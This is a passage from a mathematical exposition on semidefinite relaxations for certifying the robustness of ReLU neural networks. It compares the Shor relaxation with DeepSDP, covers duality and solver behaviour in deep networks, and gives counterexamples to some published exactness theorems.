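This advantage can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues considered $n_0$ inputs between $-1$ and 1 and one layer of $n$ neurons, with every weight chosen at random from $-1$ and $1$, and maximised the sum of the neuron outputs. The linear program's value is at least $\tfrac12nn_0$, because at the zero input each triangle lets its neuron output $n_0/2$. The semidefinite program's value is, with high probability, at most a constant times $n\sqrt{n_0}+n_0\sqrt n$. The vector picture gives this bound quickly. If $\vec p_i$ is the pre-activation vector of neuron $i$, then

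$$\sum_i y_i\le\sum_i\|\vec p_i\|\le\sqrt n\,\Bigl(\sum_i\|\vec p_i\|^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\le\sqrt{nn_0}\,\|W\|,$$

and the largest singular value $\|W\|$ of a random sign matrix is of order $\sqrt n+\sqrt{n_0}$. For $n=n_0$ the linear bound grows like $n^2$ and the semidefinite bound at most like $n^{1.5}$.

### The 2018 program and its results

For deeper networks, Raghunathan and colleagues repeat the ReLU conditions for every layer. Let $G[x^k]$ be the part of the last column that belongs to layer $k$, and $G[x^k(x^m)^T]$ the block of products between layers $k$ and $m$. With biases included, their program maximises $c^T(W^LG[x^L]+b^L)$ subject to $G\succeq 0$, a last diagonal entry of 1 and, for $k=0,\dots,L-1$,

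$$\begin{aligned}
&G[x^{k+1}]\ge 0,\qquad G[x^{k+1}]\ge W^kG[x^k]+b^k,\\
&\mathrm{diag}\,G[x^{k+1}(x^{k+1})^T]=\mathrm{diag}\bigl(W^kG[x^k(x^{k+1})^T]\bigr)+b^k\odot G[x^{k+1}],\\
&\mathrm{diag}\,G[x^k(x^k)^T]\le(\underline{x}^k+\bar{x}^k)\odot G[x^k]-\underline{x}^k\odot\bar{x}^k .
\end{aligned}$$

The last line describes the input box for $k=0$. For larger $k$, it bounds the neuron outputs of earlier layers using interval arithmetic. The last hidden layer has no such bounds, so the program still returns 1.125 for the single neuron on $[-5,1]$. The program also has no pairwise slope constraints.

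Their printed formula for the intermediate bounds omits the ReLU. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between $-1.2$ and $-0.8$, the formula would require its output to lie in that range, although the output is 0. The program would then have no feasible point and would appear to prove any claim. Replacing each negative bound with zero, as in ordinary interval propagation, fixes this.

The experiments covered three digit classifiers. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and were trained to optimise older certificates, one based on the network's gradient and the other on linear programming. The third is the adversarially trained classifier described earlier, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, for which $G$ is a 1,135 × 1,135 matrix. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify at $\epsilon=0.1$, next to the percentage on which an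 attack succeeded.

| Training | Attack succeeds | Semidefinite | Linear | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the gradient certificate | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| For the linear certificate | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Against attacks only | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The linear and gradient certificates, which are older, each did far better on the network trained for it than on the network trained for the other. The semidefinite program worked on all three networks and slightly improved on the linear certificate even on the network trained for it. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the linear certificate's failures to neurons that can be either on or off within the input set. On a typical image, these made up 20% of the neurons in the network trained for the linear certificate and 75% in the one trained for the gradient certificate.

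Some of the uncertified images may really be vulnerable to a stronger attack. After this attack, the correct digit led by only 1.2 on average for uncertified images, compared with 4.5 for certified ones.

Without the intermediate bounds, the program failed on more than 90% of the images in these tests. In the vector picture, a bound $0\le y\le\bar y$ places $\vec y$ in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $\bar y\,\vec e$. This keeps the vectors short before they enter the next layer, where long vectors produce large caps.

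By contrast, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that removing the intermediate bounds barely changed the optimal value and helped the solver converge on deep networks. But their networks had only 20 neurons per layer, and they compared only cases in which every method converged, which excluded nearly all networks with ten or more layers. For a classifier as wide as the one from 2018, the earlier result is probably the better guide.

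These figures describe the method as of 2018. Brown and colleagues later compared relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and the 2018 program was not exact on any of them. It was also too slow for large convolutional networks. With a faster solver, Dathathri and colleagues certified 88% of images for an adversarially trained convolutional digit classifier, compared with 1% for linear relaxations. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at a perturbation of 2/255, they certified 40%, compared with 6%. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds semidefinite bounds to a method that needs less computation because it propagates linear bounds through the layers. For perturbations limited in Euclidean length, it handles networks with 65,000 neurons, a size at which solving the full semidefinite program is computationally infeasible.

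### What the rank of the solution means for a user

If the solution has rank one, all its vectors are collinear with $\vec e$. Every cap has height zero, and $G$ equals $vv^T$ for an actual run of the network. The last column of $G$ contains a permitted input and all the neuron outputs it produces, so the relaxation gives the exact maximum and an input that attains it. If the maximum exceeds $d$, this input is a counterexample to the safety claim. Solvers return approximate matrices, so Zhang counts a solution as rank one when its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest. Later theorems give conditions on the network and input set that guarantee collinearity.

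The last column of a higher-rank solution still contains a permitted input, because the conditions $G_{xx}\ge x^2$ and $G_{xx}\le(l+u)x-lu$ together imply $l\le x\le u$. Running the network on this input gives a lower bound on the true maximum. The quality of this bound varies a lot across these small examples.

| Network and inputs | Rank of $G$ | Bound | True maximum | Input read from $G$ | Output there |
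|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-5,1]$ | 2 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on $[-1,1]^2$ | 2 | 2.414 | 2 | $(1,0)$ | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row the relaxation is loose, but the input is a true worst case. In the last row the bound is exact, but the input gives the smallest output instead of the largest. That network computes $|x|$, which is largest at both $-1$ and 1. Each maximiser gives a rank-one solution, and every weighted average of the two solutions is also optimal. Zhang points out that interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, so they find a rank-one solution only if it is the only solution. Here the symmetry leads them to the midpoint, $x=0$. Adding a small positive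 multiple of $x$ to the objective removes the symmetry and gives a rank-one solution near the original problem's maximiser at 1. Azuma and colleagues state the general rule that the relaxation is exact if and only if some optimal solution has rank one, whether or not the solver returns it.

A higher-rank solution can therefore leave a safety claim undecided. For the neuron on $[-5,1]$, the bound of 1.125 is too loose to prove the true claim $y\le 1.1$, and the output of 0.25 at the suggested input does not disprove the false claim $y\le 0.9$.

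The suggested input can still be useful as an attack. Zhang studied the related problem of finding the smallest image change that brings a network's output within a given distance of a chosen wrong output. On a small digit classifier with one hidden layer, the inputs taken from loose solutions did not bring the output within that distance, but they still caused the intended misclassification.

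## When DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation give the same bound

For the neuron on $[-5,1]$, DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation both gave 1.125. DeepSDP is the Lagrangian dual of the Shor relaxation, so the two bounds agree if both programs contain the same constraints and there is no duality gap.

### Matching the multipliers

Let $C$ be the symmetric matrix for which $v^TCv=c^T(W^Lx^L+b^L)$ whenever the last entry of $v$ is 1. Write each inequality of the Shor relaxation as $\mathrm{tr}(A_jG)\ge 0$ and each ReLU equation as $\mathrm{tr}(B_iG)=0$, and let $e$ again be the unit vector that picks out the constant. The relaxation is then

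$$\max_{G\succeq 0}\ \mathrm{tr}(CG)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}(A_jG)\ge 0,\qquad \mathrm{tr}(B_iG)=0,\qquad e^TGe=1 .$$

Attach a multiplier $\theta_j\ge 0$ to each inequality, a multiplier $\lambda_i$ of either sign to each ReLU equation, and a multiplier $d$ of either sign to the condition $e^TGe=1$. Collecting the terms that contain $G$ gives the Lagrangian

$$d+\mathrm{tr}(KG),\qquad K=C+\sum_j\theta_jA_j+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i-d\,ee^T .$$

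For fixed multipliers, the next step is to maximise this over all $G\succeq 0$. If $K\preceq 0$, the trace is never positive, and the maximum is $d$, at $G=0$. If $K$ has an eigenvector $w$ with a positive eigenvalue, then $G=t\,ww^T$ makes the Lagrangian grow without limit as $t$ increases. The dual problem is therefore to minimise $d$ subject to $K\preceq 0$. Since the matrices $P$, $Q$ and $S$ for a box and ReLU neurons all contain a factor of 2,

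$$2K=M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(S),$$

and the dual is DeepSDP. Azuma and colleagues give this derivation with the opposite signs. Each condition on $G$ corresponds to one unknown in DeepSDP.

| Condition in the Shor relaxation | Unknown in DeepSDP | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Input box, $G_{jj}\le(\underline{x}_j+\bar{x}_j)x_j-\underline{x}_j\bar{x}_j$ | $\gamma_j$ in $P$ | nonnegative |
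| ReLU equation, $G_{yy}=G_{zy}$ | $\lambda_i$ in $Q$ | either |
| $y_i\ge z_i$ | $\nu_i$ in $Q$ | nonnegative |
| $y_i\ge 0$ | $\eta_i$ in $Q$ | nonnegative |
| Pairwise slope constraint for neurons $i$ and $j$ | $\lambda_{ij}$ in $Q$ | nonnegative |
| Last diagonal entry of $G$ equals 1 | $d$ in $S$ | either |

The condition $G\succeq 0$ corresponds to the DeepSDP matrix inequality. For an ellipsoid, the matrix $P$ given earlier has no factor of 2, so its multiplier $\mu$ is twice the weight in the Lagrangian.

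Azuma and colleagues require $\lambda_i\ge 0$. This restriction can affect the bound only if the program has pairwise slope constraints or bounds on the neuron outputs, because otherwise the matrix inequality already forces $\lambda_i\ge 0$. In the Shor relaxation, the restriction replaces the ReLU equation with the weaker condition $G_{yy}\le G_{zy}$. Raising $G_{yy}$ would restore the equation but could violate the pairwise slope constraints, which also contain that entry. Azuma and colleagues include the pairwise slope constraints, so the program they print is the dual of a relaxation that may be weaker than theirs.

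### The same constraints on both sides

Adding an inequality to the Shor relaxation adds a multiplier to DeepSDP. For the neuron on $[-5,1]$, the inequality $y(1-y)\ge 0$ becomes $G_{yy}\le y$. Since $G\succeq 0$ also requires $y^2\le G_{yy}$, the Shor bound falls from 1.125 to 1. The DeepSDP bound also falls to 1, by the certificate given earlier. If only one program contained the inequality, the bounds would differ by 0.125. Published tables that show different bounds for the two methods compare programs with different constraints.

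Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, reached the same equivalence from another direction. They wanted to verify networks with random weights or random inputs, so they replaced the multiplier that links one layer to the next with a function of that layer's values. For an ordinary ReLU network they considered quadratic functions,

$$\lambda_k(x)=q_k^Tx+\tfrac12x^TQ_kx,$$

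with a linear function for the last layer, and relaxed the maximisation that remains for each layer to a small semidefinite program. Their Proposition 7 states that the best bound of this kind equals the dual of the 2018 relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues.

The proof splits $G$ into one smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers and requires neighbouring matrices to have the same entries for the layer they share. The entries of $q_k$ and $Q_k$ are the multipliers for these equality constraints. Splitting $G$ does not change the bound, because a matrix completion theorem allows the smaller matrices to be assembled into one positive semidefinite matrix. The theorem is sufficient only because the 2018 program has no constraints on products of variables from non-adjacent layers. A pairwise slope constraint between layers 1 and 4, for example, would involve entries that none of the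 smaller matrices contain.

Unlike the 2018 program, the layer programs of Berrada and colleagues also bound the outputs of the last hidden layer. With output bounds of 0 and 1, their version gives 1 for the neuron on $[-5,1]$, while the 2018 program gives 1.125. The equality they state therefore holds for the 2018 program with bounds on the last hidden layer's outputs added.

The final step of their proof is also incomplete. They conclude from the program's convexity that the two values are equal, but a convex program can still have a duality gap.

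### Why convexity is not enough

Josz and Henrion (2014), in *Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, cite an example by Schweighofer that shows this. Written as a maximisation, the problem is

$$\text{maximise } x_1x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad -1\le x_1\le 1,\qquad -x_2^2\ge 0 .$$

The last condition forces $x_2=0$, so the maximum is 0. The Shor relaxation also gives 0. Its condition $G_{22}\le 0$ makes that diagonal entry zero, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row, including $G_{12}$. The dual, however, has no certificate for any finite $d$. A certificate would have to write $d-x_1x_2$ as a weighted sum of the constraints plus a sum of squares. The cross term $x_1x_2$ can come only from a square that also contains $x_1^2$, and no constraint has an $x_1^2$ term to cancel it. The dual value is therefore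 infinite, although the permitted set is bounded and the relaxation is exact.

Josz and Henrion show that if the permitted points lie in a ball of radius $R$, adding the constraint $R^2-\sum_ix_i^2\ge 0$ leaves the original problem unchanged but makes the two semidefinite programs equal in value. They prove this for every order of the Lasserre hierarchy, whose first order is the Shor relaxation. The constraint bounds the trace of the lifted matrix, which is at most $1+R^2$ at order 1. *Convergence of Lasserre's hierarchy* (2020) uses the same argument for a more general class of moment problems.

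A neural network program has no explicit ball constraint on its neuron outputs, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the ReLU equations have the same effect as a ball constraint, as long as the input set is described by quadratic inequalities that bound it.

### How a bounded input set closes the gap

Ueda and colleagues bound the trace of $G$ one layer at a time. Let the input set be a box with centre $x^\star$ and half-width $\epsilon$ in each of $n_0$ coordinates, and let $t$ be the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$ that belong to the input. Adding up the box conditions gives

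$$t\le 2\,x^\star\cdot x-\|x^\star\|^2+\epsilon^2n_0 .$$

Because $\|x\|^2\le t$, this implies $(\sqrt t-\|x^\star\|)^2\le\epsilon^2n_0$, and therefore

$$t\le T_0=(\|x^\star\|+\epsilon\sqrt{n_0})^2 .$$

For the step from one layer to the next, the vector picture of the previous section helps: $\vec y$ lies on a sphere that has the pre-activation vector $\vec z$ as a diameter, so $\|\vec y\|\le\|\vec z\|$. The vector $\vec z$ is a combination of $\vec e$ and the previous layer's vectors, with the bias and weights as coefficients. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each neuron and adding up gives the recursion of Ueda and colleagues,

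$$T_{k+1}=(1+T_k)\,\|[\,W^k\ \ b^k\,]\|_F^2 ,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared weights and biases in the layer. The trace of $G$ is then at most $1+T_0+\dots+T_L$. For the neuron on $[-5,1]$, $T_0=25$ and $T_1=26$, which gives a limit of 52. The solution has trace 7.25, so the limit is loose, but it only needs to be finite.

The set of permitted matrices $G$ is therefore closed and bounded. It is also nonempty, because every run of the network gives a permitted matrix $vv^T$. So the Shor relaxation attains its maximum, and its optimal solutions form a bounded set. By a standard result that Josz and Henrion also use, the dual is then strictly feasible and the two values are equal. This step is missing from the proof by Berrada and colleagues.

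One can also check the strict feasibility of DeepSDP directly. Give all neurons in layer $k$ the same multiplier $\lambda_k$ and all inputs the same multiplier $\gamma$. Set $\lambda_L=1$, then work backwards through the layers and choose

$$\lambda_k>\lambda_{k+1}\|W^k\|^2\quad(k=L-1,\dots,1),\qquad 2\gamma>\lambda_1\|W^0\|^2 ,$$

with $\|W^k\|$ the largest singular value. The quadratic part of the DeepSDP matrix is then negative definite, and a large enough $d$ makes the whole matrix negative definite. The remaining multipliers can be small positive numbers. For every ReLU network and every box, DeepSDP can therefore certify some finite bound, however deep the network is.

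A finite bound depends on writing the box in quadratic form. If the program contained only the linear inequalities $x_j\ge\underline{x}_j$ and $x_j\le\bar{x}_j$, the entry of $G$ that represents $x_j^2$ would have no upper limit. For the single neuron on $[-1,1]$, $\vec x$ could then be arbitrarily long and the bound $\tfrac12(x+\|\vec x\|)$ arbitrarily large. DeepSDP would have no feasible multipliers for any $d$, so the two bounds would still agree, both being infinite.

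### Equal values without a best certificate

Even when the two values are equal, DeepSDP may not attain its minimum, because there may be certificates for every $d$ above the optimal value but none at the value itself. If DeepSDP is strictly feasible, the Shor relaxation attains its maximum. DeepSDP attains its minimum if the Shor relaxation is strictly feasible, meaning that it has a feasible positive definite $G$ at which all the inequalities are strict.

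A neuron that is always off can destroy strict feasibility on the Shor side. Take $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ on $[-1,1]$, whose output is always 0. Interval propagation gives the bounds $0\le y\le 0$, which enter the program as $-y^2\ge 0$. This forces $G_{yy}=0$, and no matrix with a zero on its diagonal is positive definite. The Shor bound is 0. On the DeepSDP side, every positive $d$ has the certificate

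$$d-y=\frac{1}{4d}\,(-y^2)+\frac{1}{4d}\,(y-2d)^2 .$$

The multiplier is 25 for $d=0.01$ and 2,500 for $d=0.0001$, and it grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0. At $d=0$, no certificate exists. Both sides of the identity would have to vanish at every permitted input with $y=0$, which removes the box inequality and $y\ge z$ from the sum. Comparing the remaining coefficients then gives $\eta=-1$, but $\eta$ must be nonnegative.

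A solver run on this program would produce ever larger multipliers instead of converging. Azuma and colleagues use a condition for equal values that requires both programs to have optimal solutions. This neuron does not meet that condition, even though the two values are equal.

One can repair the program by deleting the neuron, since its output is known. One can also let $\eta$ take either sign, as DeepSDP does for neurons it recognises as inactive, and then $\eta=-1$ proves $y\le 0$. Dropping the inequality $-y^2\ge 0$ restores a definite $G$ but weakens the bound to 0.125. An always-active neuron causes the same loss of definiteness if the program contains the equation $(y-z)^2=0$.

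Many networks have strictly feasible relaxations. We can often construct a strictly feasible $G$ by running the network on inputs spread over the whole input set and averaging the matrices $vv^T$. The average satisfies every condition on $G$ because the matrix from each run does. It is positive definite unless some fixed affine combination of the inputs and neuron outputs is zero on the whole input set, and it satisfies an inequality strictly if some of the inputs do. Depth alone therefore doesn't remove strict feasibility. On a small input set, however, most neurons in a deep network may behave almost like affine functions of the input, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of this average close to zero.

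### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

Ueda and colleagues found that the definite matrices become very hard to find as networks get deeper, which they call interior-point vanishing. They solved an auxiliary program that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible $G$. The networks had 20 neurons per layer and classified handwritten digits reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, and the solver used 512-bit numbers. On average, the maximum was about $2\times10^{-5}$ with 2 layers, $8\times10^{-8}$ with 6 and $4\times10^{-9}$ with 8. With 10 layers it was slightly negative, which can only be a numerical error, and the solver finished on only 18% of the problems.

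In a second experiment, they used full 28 × 28 pixel images and the ordinary version of SDPA, an interior-point solver. They trained five networks for each depth, again with 20 neurons per layer, and tested ten images on each. They counted a problem as solved if the values of the program and its dual differed by less than $10^{-6}$. The table shows the percentage solved for the 2018 program and for two weaker versions of it.

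| Layers | 2018 program | ReLU equations loosened by 0.01 | No bounds on intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Rescaling the matrix or the network's weights did not help. With either change, the solver finished 88% of the problems at 8 layers and 8% at 10, fewer than it finished for the unscaled 2018 program. The trace bound does not use the intermediate bounds, so removing them leaves the two optimal values equal.

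It is less clear why this happens. Ueda and colleagues argue that a single always-inactive neuron is enough to remove strict feasibility. Their proof requires the program to contain an upper bound of 0 for that neuron, as in the example above. But before solving, they removed every neuron for which a fast bounding method had found such a bound. An inactive neuron that this method did not detect has a positive upper bound in the program, so their proof does not show that its diagonal entry must be zero. They also prove that the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed a limit proportional to the smallest squared weight norm of any neuron. But the limit also contains the factor $1+T_k$, which can grow with depth, so it does not explain why the eigenvalue shrinks.

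The measured eigenvalues don't fully account for the solver's success either. In the small-image experiment, removing the intermediate bounds raised the average to about $1.6\times10^{-8}$ at 8 layers, though at 12 layers it was again indistinguishable from zero. But in the second experiment, the solver succeeded on every 12-layer problem without those bounds. The image sizes and solvers differed, so the comparison is only rough. A reasonable reading is that the set of feasible matrices is too thin for a numerical solver, whether or not it contains a definite matrix.

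Ueda and colleagues also computed the smallest eigenvalue for four wider networks from earlier verification research, with 2 to 9 layers of 100 neurons, and found values at or near zero. They did not test facial reduction, which replaces a semidefinite program with a smaller equivalent one, because it requires solving more semidefinite programs.

A failed run matters less for verification than for computing the exact optimum. DeepSDP itself remains strictly feasible at any depth, so a solver that cannot reduce the gap to $10^{-6}$ may still have found multipliers sufficient to prove the safety claim.

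### Six neurons solved from both sides

A network with six neurons shows both programs reaching the same value, with an optimal solution on each side. The input $x$ lies in the unit disc. Let $u_1,u_2,u_3$ be unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and let the six weight vectors $w_i$ be these three and their negatives. There are no biases, and the output is the sum of the six ReLUs. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=|z|$, the network computes

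$$f(x)=|u_1\cdot x|+|u_2\cdot x|+|u_3\cdot x| .$$

Its maximum is 2, for example at $x=u_1$, where the three terms are 1, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$.

On the Shor side, consider the matrix $G$ in which the input has mean $0$ and second moment $\tfrac12I$, so that $G[xx^T]=\tfrac12I$. These are the moments of a point chosen uniformly from the unit circle. Each pre-activation vector $\vec z_i$ then has length $1/\sqrt2$ and no component along $\vec e$. Set

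$$\vec y_i=\tfrac12\vec z_i+\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,\vec e .$$

Both $\|\vec y_i\|^2$ and $\vec y_i\cdot\vec z_i$ equal $\tfrac14$, so the ReLU equation holds. Every neuron has the output $1/(2\sqrt2)\approx 0.354$, which is larger than both 0 and its pre-activation of 0. The objective is therefore

$$6\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}=\frac{3}{\sqrt2}\approx 2.121 .$$

The actual average output over the unit circle is $6/\pi\approx1.910$. The relaxation's bound can exceed even the true maximum because the relaxation enforces each ReLU equation only on average.

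On the DeepSDP side, take $\lambda_i=\sqrt2$ for every neuron, $\mu=3/\sqrt2$ for the disc and $\nu_i=\eta_i=0$. Writing $z_i=w_i\cdot x$, these multipliers give the identity

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt2}-\sum_{i=1}^6y_i=\frac{3}{2\sqrt2}\,(1-\|x\|^2)-\sqrt2\sum_{i=1}^6y_i(y_i-z_i)+\sqrt2\sum_{i=1}^6\Bigl(y_i-\frac{z_i}{2}-\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Bigr)^2 .$$

We can check it by expanding the squares and using $\sum_iz_i=0$ and $\sum_iz_i^2=3\|x\|^2$, which follow from the symmetry of the weights. For an input in the disc, the first term on the right and the squares are nonnegative and the second term is zero, so the output is at most $3/\sqrt2$.

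The lifted matrix gives a lower bound on the values of both programs, and the multipliers give a matching upper bound, so the two values are equal. The two solutions also satisfy complementary slackness, because the vector inside each of the six squares, $\vec y_i-\tfrac12\vec z_i-\vec e/(2\sqrt2)$, is zero at the lifted point. The DeepSDP matrix is 9 × 9 and has rank 6, while $G$ has rank 3.

Adding all 15 pairwise slope constraints leaves the bound unchanged because the lifted point already satisfies them. At that point, $\vec y_i-\vec y_j=\tfrac12(\vec z_i-\vec z_j)$, so the product in each constraint is $-\tfrac14\|\vec z_i-\vec z_j\|^2$, which is never positive. The duality gap for this network is zero, and the relaxation gap is about 0.121.

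## Networks for which the bound is exact, and networks for which it is not

The six-neuron network has no duality gap, yet its certified bound is about 0.121 above the true maximum. Several published theorems describe networks for which both the duality gap and the relaxation gap are zero. Nearly all of these theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer, and some omit a condition they need, which can be identified with a single-neuron example.

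### One neuron

Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $l\le x\le u$ and $u>0$. The vector picture gave the bound

$$y\le\tfrac12\Bigl(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\Bigr),$$

and the basic program returns the largest value of the right-hand side on the interval. If $l+u\ge 0$, the right-hand side increases with $x$ and reaches $u$ at $x=u$, so the bound is exact. If $l+u<0$, the root shrinks as $x$ grows. The right-hand side then peaks where the root equals $\tfrac12|l+u|$, and this point lies inside the interval exactly when $-l>3u$. Substituting it gives

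$$\frac{(u-l)^2}{8\,|u+l|}.$$

The bound for one neuron is therefore exact if $-l\le 3u$ and loose otherwise. On $[-4.5,0.5]$, the bound is $25/32=0.78125$, while the true maximum is 0.5. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of exactly $u$ on all the intervals in the table.

| Interval | Midpoint | True maximum | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,2]$ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $[-2,1]$ | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
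| $[-3,1]$ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| $[-4.5,0.5]$ | −2 | 0.5 | 0.781 |
| $[-10,1]$ | −4.5 | 1 | 1.681 |
| $[-100,1]$ | −49.5 | 1 | 12.88 |

For a very negative $l$, the upper bound on $y$ grows like $-l/8$, although the true maximum stays at $u$. The lower bound is always exact.

In their 2025 preprint, Azuma and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for one neuron when the midpoint of the input interval plus the bias is nonnegative. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the second and third rows show.

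The criterion $-l\le 3u$ also applies to a neuron with many inputs. If the input set is a box, each input vector lies in a ball centred on the line through $\vec e$, and a weighted sum of such balls is another ball centred on that line. The pre-activation vector therefore ranges over the ball whose diameter runs from $l\vec e$ to $u\vec e$, where $l$ and $u$ come from interval propagation. If the input set is instead a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x^\star$, the limits $l$ and $u$ are $w\cdot x^\star+b\pm\epsilon\|w\|$.

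### A layer of neurons with separate inputs

If the input set is a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, each neuron depends only on its own input. Without pairwise slope constraints, the maximisation then splits into one problem per neuron. A neuron with a positive coefficient in the objective adds that coefficient times its own gap to the total gap between the bound and the true maximum, and a neuron with a negative coefficient adds nothing.

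Azuma and colleagues state in Theorem 5.8 that the bound is exact for a box input set and identity weights. Their proof applies the one-neuron result to each coordinate, which requires the midpoint condition, but the theorem omits that condition. The theorem is correct with the condition added, but false as printed, because a single neuron on $[-4.5,0.5]$ meets the printed assumptions and has a gap of 0.281.

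### The theorem for ball-shaped input sets

The much stronger Theorem 5.6 of the same preprint states that the relaxation is exact for every network with one hidden layer whose input set is a ball, whatever the weights, biases and centre. The theorem is false as stated, because the six-neuron network has a disc as its input set and a positive relaxation gap. It fails even for one neuron with one input on the interval $[-4.5,0.5]$, which is the one-dimensional ball with centre $-2$ and radius 2.5.

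The one-neuron case also locates the mistake. The proof works in two stages. It fixes the hidden vector $\vec y$ and looks for the input vector $\vec x$ closest to the centre $x^\star\vec e$ that satisfies the ReLU constraint. The answer has the form

$$\vec x=x^\star\vec e+t\,\vec y,\qquad t=1-\frac{x^\star\,(\vec y\cdot\vec e)}{\|\vec y\|^2}.$$

In Lemma 5.5, Azuma and colleagues replace the hidden vectors with their projections onto $\vec e$, which makes everything collinear, and argue that the distance to the centre does not increase. They treat coefficients such as $t$ as constants, but $t$ depends on $\vec y$.

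At the optimum on $[-4.5,0.5]$, the hidden vector has length 1.25 and component 0.78125 along $\vec e$, so $t=2$ and the distance from the centre is $2\cdot1.25=2.5$, the full radius. Projecting $\vec y$ onto $\vec e$ while keeping $t=2$ reduces the distance to about 1.56, which is inside the ball, but violates the ReLU equation because the input would be $-0.4375$ and the output 0.78125. Recomputing $t$ for the projected vector gives $t=3.56$ and a distance of 2.78, which is outside the ball.

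The paper has since appeared in *Computational Optimization and Applications* under a new title. The two counterexamples show that the theorem needs some condition on the centre and the weights.

A weaker statement does hold. Suppose the rows $w_i$ of the weight matrix are perpendicular to one another and every pre-activation $m_i$ at the centre of the ball is nonnegative. Write the pre-activation vectors as $m_i\vec e+\vec p_i$. Because the rows are perpendicular, the ball constraint becomes

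$$\sum_i\frac{\|\vec p_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2}\le\epsilon^2 .$$

The spherical cap limits the output of neuron $i$ to $m_i+\|\vec p_i\|$, and the output is at least $\max(0,\,m_i-\|\vec p_i\|)$. Replacing each $\vec p_i$ with $\|\vec p_i\|\,\vec e$ or $-\|\vec p_i\|\,\vec e$, according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the objective, attains these limits and still satisfies the ball constraint. The new vectors are collinear and correspond to an actual input, so the bound is exact for every objective. The neuron on $[-4.5,0.5]$ violates the condition on the centre. The six-neuron network satisfies that condition, but its weight vectors are not perpendicular.

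### Neurons that share inputs

In most layers, neurons share inputs, and the known exactness results for such layers require a larger relaxation. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) uses order 2 of the hierarchy whose first order is the Shor relaxation. At order 2, the multipliers can be polynomials instead of numbers, and the certificate can contain products of up to four variables.

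They consider a box and one hidden layer, remove the neurons that interval bounds show to be always on or always off, and connect two undecided neurons if they share an input. Their theorem requires each undecided neuron to be connected to at most one other. The problem then falls apart into single neurons and pairs. Each pair must meet two conditions:

- The shared inputs enter both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
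- Whatever value the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on or off.

The objective must also depend on a pair's inputs only through that shared sum and the two pre-activations. Under these conditions, the order-2 bound is exact.

Their example has four inputs between $-1$ and 1 and the pre-activations

$$z_1=\tfrac12x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=-\tfrac12x_1+x_3,\qquad z_3=x_4,\qquad z_4=x_2+2 .$$

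The network's output is $y_1+2y_2-y_3+y_4$. The fourth neuron is always on. The other three are undecided, and only the first two of these share an input coordinate. The true maximum output is 6.5, at the input $(-1,1,1,-1)$. A solver found the order-2 certificate for the first two neurons with an error of about $10^{-8}$ in its coefficients.

The Shor relaxation is slightly loose here, even with the fourth neuron replaced by $x_2+2$. In the vector picture, unit vectors $\vec x_1$, $\vec x_2$ and $\vec x_3$ in a plane at angles of 156, 8 and −6 degrees to $\vec e$ satisfy all the constraints, apart from any pairwise slope constraint, and give an objective of about 6.509.

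The proof for the pairs builds on the one-neuron results from the earlier paper, which Azuma and colleagues restate without the midpoint condition. At order 1 that would be wrong, but at order 2 the condition is unnecessary for a neuron on an interval. For $u=1$ and any $l$, the identity

$$1-y=(1-y)^2+y\,(1-y)^2+y^2(1-x)-y\cdot y(y-x)$$

proves $y\le1$. On the right are a square, two valid inequalities multiplied by squares, and the ReLU equation multiplied by $-y$. A similar identity proves the sloping side of the triangle relaxation.

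These conditions exclude most trained networks. In a fully connected layer, every neuron normally receives every input, so no neuron has private inputs and no pair can meet the second condition. The theorem then applies only if at most one neuron is undecided. Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases in which a neuron shares inputs with several others, or in which two neurons depend on different combinations of the shared inputs.

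### Reaching a target output

Zhang proved exactness for the attack problem mentioned earlier, in which the smallest input change must bring the output within a distance $\rho$ of a target. For one neuron with starting input $\hat x$ and target $\hat z$, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } |x-\hat x|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\hat z|\le\rho .$$

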